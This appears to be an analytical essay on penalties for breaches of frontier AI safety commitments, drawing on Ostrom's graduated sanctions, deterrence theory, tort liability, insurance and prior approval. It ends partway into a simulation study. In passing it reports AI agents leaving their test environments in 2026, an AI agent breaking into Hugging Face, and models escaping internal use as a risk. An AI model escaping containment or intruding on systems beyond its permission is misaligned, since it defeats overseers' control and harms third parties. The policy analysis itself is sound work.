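# Graduated sanctions for breaches of frontier AI safety commitments

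## Safety commitments, breaches and graduated sanctions

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start mild and increase as offences multiply or grow more serious. Most scholarly interest in them comes from the study of villages that share water, pasture or timber, and their possible use for artificial intelligence is a newer subject. Since 2023 frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, guard the models against theft and hold back any model they cannot make safe. Such a promise is a safety commitment, whether or not a law backs it. The two best-known joint commitments set no penalty for a breach, which leaves open what the penalty should be and how severe it should be for a first breach. The main alternative to a graduated sanction is a strict sanction, which is the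 same for every breach and usually severe.

### Ostrom's fifth principle

The best-known version of the idea comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the Philippines that had managed a shared resource for generations, and identified eight design principles that help explain why these communities lasted. Under the fifth, people who break the rules are likely to receive graduated sanctions, "depending on the seriousness and context of the offense", from other users of the resource, officials who answer to those users, or both. Ostrom was surprised that the participants did the policing themselves, without waiting for the state, and that their first penalties were very low.

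The fine books of medieval Castellón, an irrigation community in eastern Spain, record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, among roughly 1,000 households. Guards and farmers brought the cases. The rules allowed heavy fines, but offenders paid a few pennies at most, depending on the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. Two-thirds of the people who paid a fine in a given year do not appear in the book again. Ostrom estimates that there were about 200 recorded thefts of water out of some 25,000 chances to steal, a rate of 0.8 per cent, which would still be low if the guards had missed three thefts in every four. These figures cannot isolate the effect of the small fines, because the community also did a great deal of checking, and about a third of the farmers would have had a run-in with a guard in any one year.

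Ostrom argues that sanctions should start mild because even someone who accepts the rules and usually keeps them may break them under pressure, for example by taking water out of turn when a crop is dying. The neighbour who catches that person could be in the same position next year and want some understanding. A small penalty is enough to remind the offender of the rules, and because everyone hears of the incident, the offender has to behave well to keep a good reputation. A large fine on someone already in difficulty may cause resentment and make another breach more likely.

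The argument also rests on how people decide whether to comply. Ostrom borrows the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" from Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers, most of whom pay voluntarily as long as they believe that others are paying too and that the state will coerce those who do not. Such people need a sanction to provide evidence that somebody notices cheating, and a token fine is enough for that. Ostrom later restates the argument in *Reformulating the Commons* (2000), adding that mild penalties provide this evidence "without making all rule infractions into major criminal events".

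Finally, occasional offenders stay in the group, because the aim is to get them to comply again. The community keeps harsher measures, up to banishment, for repeat offenders. All this assumes that those who punish know the offender's circumstances well, which is easy enough among people who share a canal.

"Graduated sanctions" can mean penalties that rise with repeated breaches or penalties that rise with the seriousness of the breach. Ostrom's wording of the principle mentions seriousness and context, but much of the reasoning behind it concerns repeat offenders. The difference rarely matters much among irrigators, because one stolen turn of water does about as much harm as another. But suppose one AI developer publishes a test report a week late for the fifth time, and another, for the first time, releases a model without the safeguards it had promised against biological weapons. Penalties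 based on repetition would be harsher for the late reporter, while most people would want harsher penalties for the other company, as would happen if penalties were based on seriousness.

Graduated sanctions require a measure of how serious a breach is, which could be the harm it did or the risk it created. A developer that skips a safety test may hurt nobody immediately, yet fail to learn that its model is dangerous. This is a precursor breach, meaning one that does little harm itself but makes serious harm more likely. It would rank lowest on a scale based on harm, but may belong near the top of one based on risk.

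### What developers have promised

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises at the White House. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) commits them to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to reward people who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, to publish a report on the abilities and limits of each major new model, to prioritise research on societal risks, and to build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer. The promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than any at the frontier at the time. Some promises, such as publishing reports, are easy to check, but it seems hard to prove that a company has failed to prioritise a field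 of research.

The companies intended these promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground. The document contains no penalty and no procedure for amending them. The closest thing to a penalty is possible action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that a company that broke its promises could face the FTC, which can act against deceptive practices and has used that power against broken public promises. A further White House pact followed in September 2026.

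The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, and four joined later. According to AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, state what it would do if a model reached one, and publish all this before the next summit, in France. The strongest commitment, in the fourth of eight numbered paragraphs, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing can keep the risk below the threshold.

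Each company decides when its promise not to develop or deploy applies. It sets the risk threshold, with "input from trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Accountability depends on the company's internal governance and on public disclosure, with an exception for sensitive commercial information. The text includes no penalties. Signatories may also change their approach if they publish an update with their reasons, and this permission covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one that contains the promise.

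The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, which are developers' own rules for judging when a model is dangerous and what they will then do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the organisation that introduced the concept in 2023, counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. The core of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which METR reprints, is typical. A model reaches the "High" level when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches the "Critical" level when it opens a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place while still developing it.

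Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a model's release, and eight include conditions for halting its development. All twelve address accountability and revision. None of the nine common elements that METR compares is a penalty. Ordinarily, the developer writes the framework, applies it, judges its own compliance and rewrites it when it sees fit. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) "a living document" and issued eight versions of it between September 2023 and May 2026. A California statute now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. OpenAI (2026) responded to that statute and to European rules by adding a Frontier Governance Framework, while keeping its older framework as the foundation.

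### Kinds of breach

A breach is a failure to do what a commitment in force requires. The simplest kind is a missed deadline. Under its first framework, Anthropic had to test its models every three months, and in October 2024 it disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late. Its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) also lists a skipped procedure from the same period: some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The three-day delay is trivial, but the missing techniques are a precursor breach, because a dangerous model can pass a weak test. Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. It may well have been right, but no one outside the company made that judgment.

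When a safety commitment has no deadline, it is hard to say when a company has breached it. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Such a company can always reply that it is still working on it, so an outsider who wants to impose a penalty must first decide how long a delay counts as a breach.

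In a harmful outcome, the damage has already happened. For example, thieves might copy model weights that a developer had promised to guard but left exposed, then use the model to attack hospitals. Harm alone does not prove a breach, because a developer could keep every promise and still release something that hurts people. A near miss is an event that could have caused grave harm but caused little or none, so the absence of harm does not prove that all was well. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments make this category relevant.

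It is debatable whether open weakening, in which a developer publicly rewrites a commitment to demand less, counts as a breach. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework with a third version and, as Semafor reported, dropped its pledge to pause development if the abilities of its models far outstripped safety research. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. According to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers regarded the change as a broken promise. Anthropic could answer that it had always reserved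 the right to revise its framework.

Both positions are defensible, which makes it hard to punish a developer for weakening a commitment. Once the new version takes effect, nobody can breach the old one. The Seoul text requires a signatory that changes course to explain why publicly, and Anthropic did. Revision can also clear a developer's record. After its overdue tests in 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, on the ground that haste had been making the tests worse. That explanation is plausible, but a developer that wanted to avoid escalating sanctions for repeated breaches could also extend each deadline as it missed it, and would never face more than the first sanction.

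Nobody in 2023 knew how to write safety commitments well, and a blanket penalty for weakening them would lead developers to keep bad rules or promise less at the start. A more workable sanction would depend on how the developer made the change, and could apply, for instance, to a rewrite made without notice or reasons, or to one made just as a model is about to cross the old threshold.

Ostrom's communities had less of this problem because most people affected by a rule could take part in changing it, which is her third design principle. No irrigator in Castellón could get a longer turn at the water by changing the timetable alone. Ostrom's farmers agreed to follow the rules on condition that the others did too, and some developers' commitments are also conditional. Anthropic's 2026 policy has an appendix of commitments that apply when the company can be confident that its competitors are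 doing the same, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Conditional promises can keep a whole group compliant or lead all its members to lower their standards, and much depends on whether members can see what the others are doing. Developers can't observe each other's tests the way a farmer can watch the next headgate.

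### Four sanctions and the first serious breach

Four kinds of sanction are available without a new regulator: reputational damage, exclusion from industry bodies, loss of government access and investor pressure. A developer whose breach becomes known can lose the trust of customers, employees and the public. Fellow developers can suspend or expel it from the forums in which they share safety information and set standards. It can also lose public contracts or its working relations with state agencies. Those who own or finance the company can press it through votes, questions and the supply of capital. Each sanction could start small, with a private warning or a pointed question, and then escalate.

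Ostrom also identified a limit to the fifth principle. In some situations, a single infraction can harm others so much, and benefit the offender so much, that "100% compliance is essential". Her example is Shiwa, a Japanese village where, during a severe drought, anyone who broke a dike could take water that others needed. Even the guards were tempted, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over. The village relied on making it nearly impossible to commit a breach unseen, and Ostrom's account does not mention heavier fines.

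Frontier AI may come to resemble Shiwa more than Castellón. The Seoul signatories set their thresholds for severe risks, and the frameworks cover weapons that could kill on a very large scale and systems that escape their developers' control. Some of the resulting harm would be unrecoverable, meaning that no later penalty, payment or repair could restore what people had lost. Sanctions that escalate with repetition assume that there will be a second offence to punish more severely. However, the lapses described above are small, and severe punishment for a test that ran three days late would give every developer a reason to stop disclosing such lapses.

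The central question is whether penalties that start mild, for late tests and skipped procedures, can prevent a developer's first serious breach. If they cannot, some breaches will call for a strict sanction, and some steps will need prior approval from someone outside the developer.

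## Deterrence theory when the first violation may be unrecoverable

The economic theory of deterrence treats a breach as a gamble. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, supposed that people commit an offence when they expect to come out ahead, and the same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to keep a promise. Let G be what a developer gains from a breach, for instance by skipping a test and releasing a model two months sooner. Let d be the probability that somebody detects the breach and imposes the penalty, and let S be the size of that penalty. For a developer that cares only about its average profit, the breach does not pay if

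d × S > G.

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine that an offender has a one-in-ten chance of paying, which deters about as well as a certain fine of $100. Severity can therefore substitute for detection, and it saves money because inspectors must be paid, while increasing a fine tenfold costs almost nothing. Taken to its end, this reasoning favours rare checks and ruinous penalties, even for a first violation. Polinsky and Shavell's *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment* (1984) credits Becker with first showing that the best fine for offenders who are indifferent to risk is everything they own.

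Economists have since found reasons to set penalties below the maximum. Garvie and Keeler (1994) mention that some offenders dislike risk and that a penalty already at its maximum cannot rise for a worse offence. The second reason matters more for AI developers.

### Marginal deterrence

Stigler argued in 1970 that a uniform penalty gives an offender no reason to choose a small offence over a large one. If thieves lose a hand for taking five dollars, they may as well take $5,000. A harsher punishment for the larger theft would discourage them from taking more, an effect Stigler calls marginal deterrence. If every breach of a safety framework led to the same ban on selling the model, a developer that had skipped one required test would face no further penalty for skipping the others, or for releasing the model after a test had shown it to be dangerous.

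The penalty for a late report has to be light enough to leave room for a much heavier one for an unsafe release. Mookherjee and Png's *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (1994) models authorities that monitor all levels of an activity at the same rate. It finds that, among minor acts, expected penalties should rise more slowly than the harm does, and that the law should permit some very minor acts altogether, which might well include finishing a test three days late.

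All this supports penalties that rise with seriousness. Stigler argues separately for leniency toward first offenders, because they may have offended almost by accident and be unlikely to do it again, in which case a heavy punishment is wasted expense. He compares the problem to statistical sampling, because each further observation gives a better estimate of how prone somebody is to offend. Leniency on these grounds makes sense where society can safely wait for more observations.

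Stigler also notes that frequent offenders are likely to be caught eventually, so a professional criminal does best with a few very large offences. Penalties that rise only with repetition strengthen that incentive. If the first breach draws a light penalty whatever its size, a calculating developer should save its first breach for when it would gain the most.

### When the offender cannot pay

A penalty is also limited by what the offender can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers someone with $30,000 who may cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the liability as if it were $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe. Such offenders are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot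 pay in full for the harm they cause, and the amount that nobody can collect does not deter them. In the formula, S stops growing once it reaches the developer's assets.

The problem is worse under strict liability, a legal rule that makes whoever causes a harm pay for it, however careful they were. (Strict liability differs from a strict sanction because the amount owed still varies with the harm.) Under the usual rule, negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Good precautions therefore remove its liability entirely, whereas under strict liability they only make an accident less likely.

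*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and can choose among three levels of safety spending. The last two columns below show the cost of precautions plus the expected loss, first for the developer under strict liability, which can lose no more than its $5 billion, and then for society as a whole.

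| Precautions | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer would choose basic precautions, though comprehensive ones are by far the best for everyone else. A negligence rule would partly correct this. If a court would accept the advanced precautions as reasonable care, the developer could spend $50 million to avoid an expected $60 million in liability. But if the court insisted on comprehensive precautions, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid that $60 million, and would rather be negligent. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule gives a significant incentive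 to adopt either of the higher levels. On these figures, that seems too optimistic for comprehensive precautions, unless a court would also give some credit for partial efforts.

Insolvency also undermines marginal deterrence. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for and is awaiting judgment. Its best chance of survival may be a reckless project that could earn enough to pay the damages, and it has little left to lose if that project also goes wrong. Finance scholars call this gambling for resurrection, and it might well lead an AI company to race faster.

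If the harm is unrecoverable, there may be nobody left to collect the penalty. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of a longer law review article, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that no one can sue after human extinction. Even if the courts survive, the damage may bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Governments can back insurers in some disasters, but *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), which proposes such a scheme, concedes that a government would also be judgment-proof if the harm were existential. The people who run a developer would suffer in such a catastrophe too, which must restrain them somewhat, but only in proportion to their own loss rather than the total.

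### Three breaches before the penalty bites

Consider a ladder that starts with a private warning, moves to a public one and imposes a serious penalty only for the third breach. A developer that ignores warnings will have committed three breaches by the time the penalty arrives. If each carries an independent probability q of unrecoverable harm, the chance that at least one of the three causes it is

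1 − (1 − q)³.

This comes to about 0.3% when q = 0.1%, about 3% when q = 1%, and 27% when q = 10%.

These figures make the ladder look safer than it is, because it counts only detected breaches. If outsiders detect one breach in four, a persistent offender will commit twelve on average by the third detection. The risk of unrecoverable harm along the way is then about 1.2% at q = 0.1% and about 67% at q = 10%. The risk also rises with the number of developers. Five companies that each commit three breaches run a combined risk of about 1.5% at q = 0.1% and 79% at q = 10%.

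Whether a mild first penalty is acceptable therefore depends on the type of breach. A late report is so unlikely to lead to disaster that a regulator could tolerate dozens of them and learn something about each company from them. Releasing a model that has crossed a developer's own threshold for catastrophic risk, without the promised safeguards, could plausibly carry a much higher chance of disaster. Even a severe penalty after the first such breach comes too late for the 10% of cases in which the harm has already happened, so its severity is useful only if the threat of it prevents that breach.

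Skipped tests are the hardest breaches to classify because q is unknown and the test was the way to find it out. Skipping a test on a small update to a familiar model is probably harmless, but if the model is much stronger than its predecessors, nobody can responsibly say that q is 0.1% and not 5%. The classification therefore has to depend on what people knew at the time and on what the developer chose not to find out. Even at q = 0.1%, three tolerated breaches carry a combined risk of about 0.3%. If the harm would cost $1 trillion, that is an expected loss of about $3 billion. If the harm were human extinction, hardly anyone would accept that risk in exchange for gentler enforcement.

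### What a mild first penalty deters

Graduated sanctions might still work if the penalty for a first breach were enough to deter it. In the table below, a breach is worth $200 million to a developer, as an early release of a popular model might be. The middle column gives the penalty at which the breach stops being profitable. The last column gives that penalty if a developer also loses the gain when caught, for example because it must withdraw the model until it has done the missing tests.

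| Chance of detection | Penalty needed | Penalty needed if the developer also loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $222 million | $22 million |
| 50% | $400 million | $200 million |
| 20% | $1,000 million | $800 million |
| 5% | $4,000 million | $3,800 million |

If a breach earns the developer $200 million, a first fine of $1 million will not deter it, because the developer would keep $199 million even if detection were certain. Better auditing cannot make up for a penalty smaller than the gain, yet many proposals for AI oversight focus mostly on auditing. A fine of $250 million is enough if outsiders detect more than 80% of breaches.

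Heavier penalties for repeat breaches do somewhat deter a first breach, because a developer that expects to be tempted again would face a heavier penalty next time. But the most it loses by breaching now is the chance to breach later under the lighter penalty. If the first penalty is far smaller than the gain from a breach, a company that wants to break its promise only once, for the release that matters most, will do so.

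A small fine can work when the gain from a breach is also small. If skipping a procedure saves $100,000 in staff time, a $1 million fine deters it as long as the chance of detection is above 10%. The irrigators of medieval Castellón were in roughly this position, since a turn of water was worth a modest amount and guards and neighbours were always nearby.

The last column suggests that mild penalties can deter more if the developer must also give up what it gained from the violation. When detection is likely, taking back the gain provides most of the deterrence, and an extra $22 million is enough. This remedy loses most of its effect when detection is rare, because a developer that isn't caught keeps everything. Some of the gain from an early release also can't be taken back, because the developer keeps the customers it won and what it learned from them even after a withdrawal.

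### Why start mild at all

Most of the calculations so far that weigh against graduated sanctions concern large breaches with large gains. A penalty for a precursor breach, such as a skipped test, applies while the developer still has assets and a court still exists to collect it. The penalty only has to exceed what the developer saves by skipping the test, not equal the harm of a catastrophe, and that saving may be very small when no release is waiting on the result. If a catastrophe usually requires several lapses, moderate penalties for each lapse could do more to prevent it than an enormous penalty for the catastrophe itself.

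Outsiders rarely see how a developer runs its tests, so they can learn of a breach most easily if the company reports it. A company will report a breach if the penalty for doing so is smaller than the expected penalty for keeping quiet. Suppose a developer gains $200 million from a breach, the penalty for a concealed breach is $4 billion if detected, and outsiders detect one in ten. The expected penalty for keeping quiet is then $400 million, so the developer would rather report the breach and pay $300 million. Because both amounts exceed the $200 million gain, the breach is unprofitable either way. The penalty for reporting an honest mistake that brought the company nothing could be nominal.

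Lighter penalties for developers that report their own breaches work only because concealed breaches are punished severely. If the penalty for concealed breaches were also light, the penalty for reported ones would have to be set below an amount already too small to deter.

Developers that keep their commitments may still be punished by mistake. Suppose outsiders detect 50% of breaches but also wrongly find a breach in 10% of the cases where there is none. Deterrence depends on the difference between the two rates, so the penalty needed to deter a breach that gains the developer $200 million rises from $400 million, the figure without false findings, to $500 million. A compliant developer can then expect to lose $50 million each time someone checks. Stigler likewise notes that convicting innocent people reduces the advantage of obeying the law. Repeated findings are stronger evidence of guilt.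 One finding is five times as likely against a guilty developer as against an innocent one, and three in a row are 125 times as likely, provided that the errors are independent. This is probably the best theoretical reason to let penalties rise with repetition, but doing so means accepting the risk that q measures.

Finally, people obey rules more readily when they regard the enforcement as fair. This idea is central to the best-known defence of graduated enforcement, *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They picture a regulator's powers as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion, and most cases end there. If a company refuses to cooperate, the regulator moves up through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending or revoking the company's licence at the narrow top. It moves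 back down when the company cooperates. They argue that punishing at once treats well-meaning managers as crooks and destroys the goodwill that makes them comply without supervision.

The pyramid also requires a severe penalty at the top. Persuasion works at the base because everyone knows what the regulator can do next. Ayres and Braithwaite add that an agency that can only revoke licences is weak in practice, since the public will accept such a drastic step only for extraordinary offences, and companies know this. An intermediate penalty that a regulator will use has a larger d than a ruinous one that it won't. The voluntary AI commitments of 2023 and 2024 have a base of talk and disclosure but no severe penalty at the top.

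Braithwaite's later *Restorative Justice and Responsive Regulation* (2002) argues for a presumption that regulators start at the base of the enforcement pyramid, with dialogue, however serious the offence, even when a nuclear operator's violations put thousands of lives at risk. A regulator should override this presumption only for compelling reasons, as the police would with a hostage-taker who has killed once and threatens to kill again. The nuclear example is persuasive because an inspector can stand in the control room during the conversation and shut the plant if the conversation fails. Starting with dialogue is much riskier when the regulator learns of the violation only after the model is public, because no later sanction can bring back weights that the developer has released for anyone to download.

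### Severe penalties for a first breach

The alternative is to punish the first serious breach severely. If d × S exceeds G from the start, a calculating developer never commits the breach, and the three-breach problem does not arise. This is compatible with marginal deterrence as long as only grave breaches carry severe penalties and trivial ones carry light penalties.

A developer can lower d, the chance of detection, by keeping fewer records, limiting who sees the results or choosing tests that are unlikely to find anything, and a bigger penalty gives it more reason to do so. With a $2 billion penalty and a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $400 million, enough to deter a breach worth $200 million to the developer. If the developer can cut the chance of detection to 5%, the expected penalty falls to $100 million, and the breach is profitable again as long as hiding it costs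 less than $100 million. A $20 million penalty would not have deterred the breach either, but it would have given the developer little reason to hide it.

Ramakrishnan finds the same incentive in ordinary lawsuits. A company that investigates its product's dangers can later show that it was diligent, but it also creates evidence that it knew of the risk. That evidence can expose it to punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the wrongdoer. This is especially worrying for AI because outsiders depend on developers to discover the risks. A severe sanction that made companies look less closely for risks could leave everyone less safe, even if it prevented some breaches.

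Supporters of severe penalties can reply that hiding a breach should be a separate offence with a heavier penalty than the breach itself. Ramakrishnan outlines several such rules for legislatures to consider. A developer that harmed someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident would pay more than the value of the harm. It would pay a further amount if it had not employed independent investigators, and after a catastrophe its officers and directors could be personally liable. These rules penalise failing to investigate, which a court can often establish without knowing what the developer would have found. Ramakrishnan still doubts that they could fully offset the incentive to stay ignorant. They would at least make ignorance expensive, and severe penalties for a first breach seem unwise without them.

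### Prior approval

Under prior approval, a developer may not take a step until someone outside the company has allowed it. Shavell lists direct regulation of safety among the remedies for judgment-proof offenders because it makes a company take precautions before it starts, when its lack of assets does not yet matter. The argument is stronger for unrecoverable harm. A penalty deters only through what the developer expects to happen later, whereas prior approval can stop the harm even if the developer is reckless, mistaken or close to bankruptcy.

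Requiring prior approval makes a breach much easier to detect, though penalties are still needed because a developer may go ahead without permission. Anyone can see that a company has released a model without a permit, whereas outsiders can hardly tell whether it tested the model thoroughly. With d close to 1, and an order to withdraw the model taking back most of the gain, the extra penalty could be fairly modest. This advantage disappears for work inside the company. A developer can train a model, or use it for the company's own research, without any customer noticing, and Ramakrishnan lists models escaping from internal use as one way serious harm might occur. Approval for those steps would need inspectors or some way to monitor computing power.

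Critics of prior approval can object that the approver will not know what to require. Shavell himself warns that safety regulation is only as good as the authority's ability to design it, and most AI expertise is inside the companies. Many of the independent groups that test models were founded by former employees of the developers, as Ramakrishnan notes, and they depend on the companies' goodwill for access. An approver without enough expertise might approve a dangerous model, giving it official credibility, or block a safe one that would have done a great deal of good.

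The approver does not have to invent the precautions, which partly answers this objection. It can require the developer to show that its model is safe and refuse permission if the case is weak. This places the burden of uncertainty on the company, which can best reduce it. With a legal right of access, outside testers would not have to rely on the companies' goodwill. Ramakrishnan argued in 2024 that regulation of this kind might be premature but, after models with highly dangerous abilities arrived, concluded that independent parties need legal power to check developers' work before the risks turn into harm. Mistaken refusals would still do harm, and the best way to limit it is to require approval only for steps where q could be large.

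### Strict liability

Liability appeals to people who distrust regulators because nobody has to decide in advance which precautions a developer should take. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that it directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm it caused even if nobody could prove carelessness, so it would have a reason to look for precautions that no court or regulator had thought of.

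The idea moved quickly from law reviews into politics in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill on liability for AI catastrophes, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and favoured another that would require safety plans and incident reports. In July it emerged that an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, responded that American law already has a suitable rule, the one for ultrahazardous activities such as blasting, which carry some danger however careful people are. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which argues for model state legislation. Its draft bill would classify developing or releasing a frontier model as abnormally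 dangerous and bar developers from arguing in their defence that the model had acted autonomously.

By October the debate had reached Congress, where Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, circulated a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have also pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says he thinks courts are generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, so legislation may well be necessary. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*,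 warns that strict liability might not work, and that it might curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers.

Ramakrishnan makes the most thorough case against strict liability, and judgment-proofness is only part of it. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps attackers, but it may help defenders more, and strict liability makes the developer pay for the attacks without crediting it for the defence. Strict liability could also reduce what the public learns, because it gives victims less reason to investigate what happened inside the company. Victims who must prove negligence have to find that evidence, and the resulting publicity often deters companies more than the damages do. Strict liability may even favour publishing a model's weights, which is the riskier way to release it, because the victims of a cyberattack will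 then struggle to show which model the attacker used. Nothing offsets that advantage under strict liability, whereas under negligence a court could hold the reckless release against the developer.

Weil argues against preferring negligence because a negligence case depends on identifying a precaution that the defendant should have taken, and there may be none when a model behaves in a way that current science can neither predict nor prevent. The only careless act may have been building the model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts do find it negligent to market a product that is too dangerous to sell, and that a jury would have little sympathy for a company that released a model it knew it could not control. Ramakrishnan probably has the stronger legal argument, but Weil's concern still matters for deterrence, because a developer that expects years of argument over what was reasonable will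 discount the penalty.

Neither rule does much to deter precursor breaches. Liability scales with the harm that occurs, so a developer that skips a vital test pays nothing if no harm follows. In that sense, liability is a graduated sanction whose severity depends on the outcome of a breach, and therefore on luck. It can support penalties for broken promises but is a poor substitute for them.

Compulsory insurance might fill some of the gap, since an insurer charges for risk before anything has gone wrong. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a scheme borrowed from nuclear power, in which the developer alone would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap. The cap would make the risk insurable, and a company can't pay more than its assets in any case. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) assumes insurers could largely cover about $20 billion,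 a small fraction of the losses from the trillion-dollar disasters that worry Ramakrishnan. In Shavell's model, insurance makes companies more careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take and adjusts the price accordingly. If it cannot, a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than one with its own assets at stake. Insurers would therefore need access to developers' testing that regulators lack.

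### Punitive damages for limited harm

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil suggests making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one occurs, because nobody could collect damages afterward. When an AI system causes a limited harm and the same conduct also risked an uninsurable one, the developer would owe punitive damages that reflect the larger risk.

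Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident costing $100 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The risk of disaster has an expected cost of $10 million. No court could recover that after a disaster, but a court could charge the developer for the risk when a smaller accident happens. Since only one in every hundred such releases causes a smaller accident, the court would add $1 billion to the $100 million in compensation. The developer then faces the full expected cost of its decision, $11 million, and will release the model only if it expects to gain more than that.

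This is a severe penalty for what may be a first offence, and its size depends on the risk the developer took. It has no penalty-free steps, and the damages for a near miss that did some harm could be as large as the danger it revealed. It also preserves marginal deterrence, because a limited accident unrelated to catastrophic risk would bring no extra damages.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that punitive damages for harm that never occurred would be unprecedented in American law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. It adds that courts might struggle to find small harms that actually correlate with uninsurable ones, and that the resulting signal to developers would be indirect and noisy. Weil accepts that current law reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change it. The noise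 is a harder problem, because no experience could show a jury's estimate of the risk to be wrong. In the example, a jury that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 would award $10 billion.

A deeper difficulty is that the scheme needs warning shots, limited accidents that come before the large one. If they were a hundred times rarer in the example, at 1 in 10,000 releases, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, and many developers would be judgment-proof again. In an exchange with readers of the summary, Weil agreed that the proposal would work badly if decision-makers expected few warning shots. Weil also recognized that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely, and suggested awarding the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large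 one. That is the right test, though a court would need to understand the technology well to apply it.

For developers that expect no warning shots, or that underrate the danger, Weil would require liability insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not train or release such a model until an insurer agreed to sell it a policy it could afford. This is a form of prior approval, with an insurer in place of the regulator.

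## Simulations and laboratory experiments on graduated and strict punishment

The calculations in the previous section treat each developer separately and assume that punishment costs nothing. In practice, developers watch and copy each other, and somebody has to pay for enforcement. Researchers study these complications with simulations, in which computer-modelled players repeat a game many times and the strategies that earn most tend to spread, and with experiments in which people play similar games. In some simulations graduated punishment produces more cooperation, and in others strict punishment does, mostly because researchers make different assumptions about what punishment costs.

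### The collective-risk game

Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, simulated a collective-risk game, a common model of climate negotiations. In their version, four players start with 1 unit each and can contribute 0.1. If fewer than three contribute, then with probability r all four lose whatever they have left.

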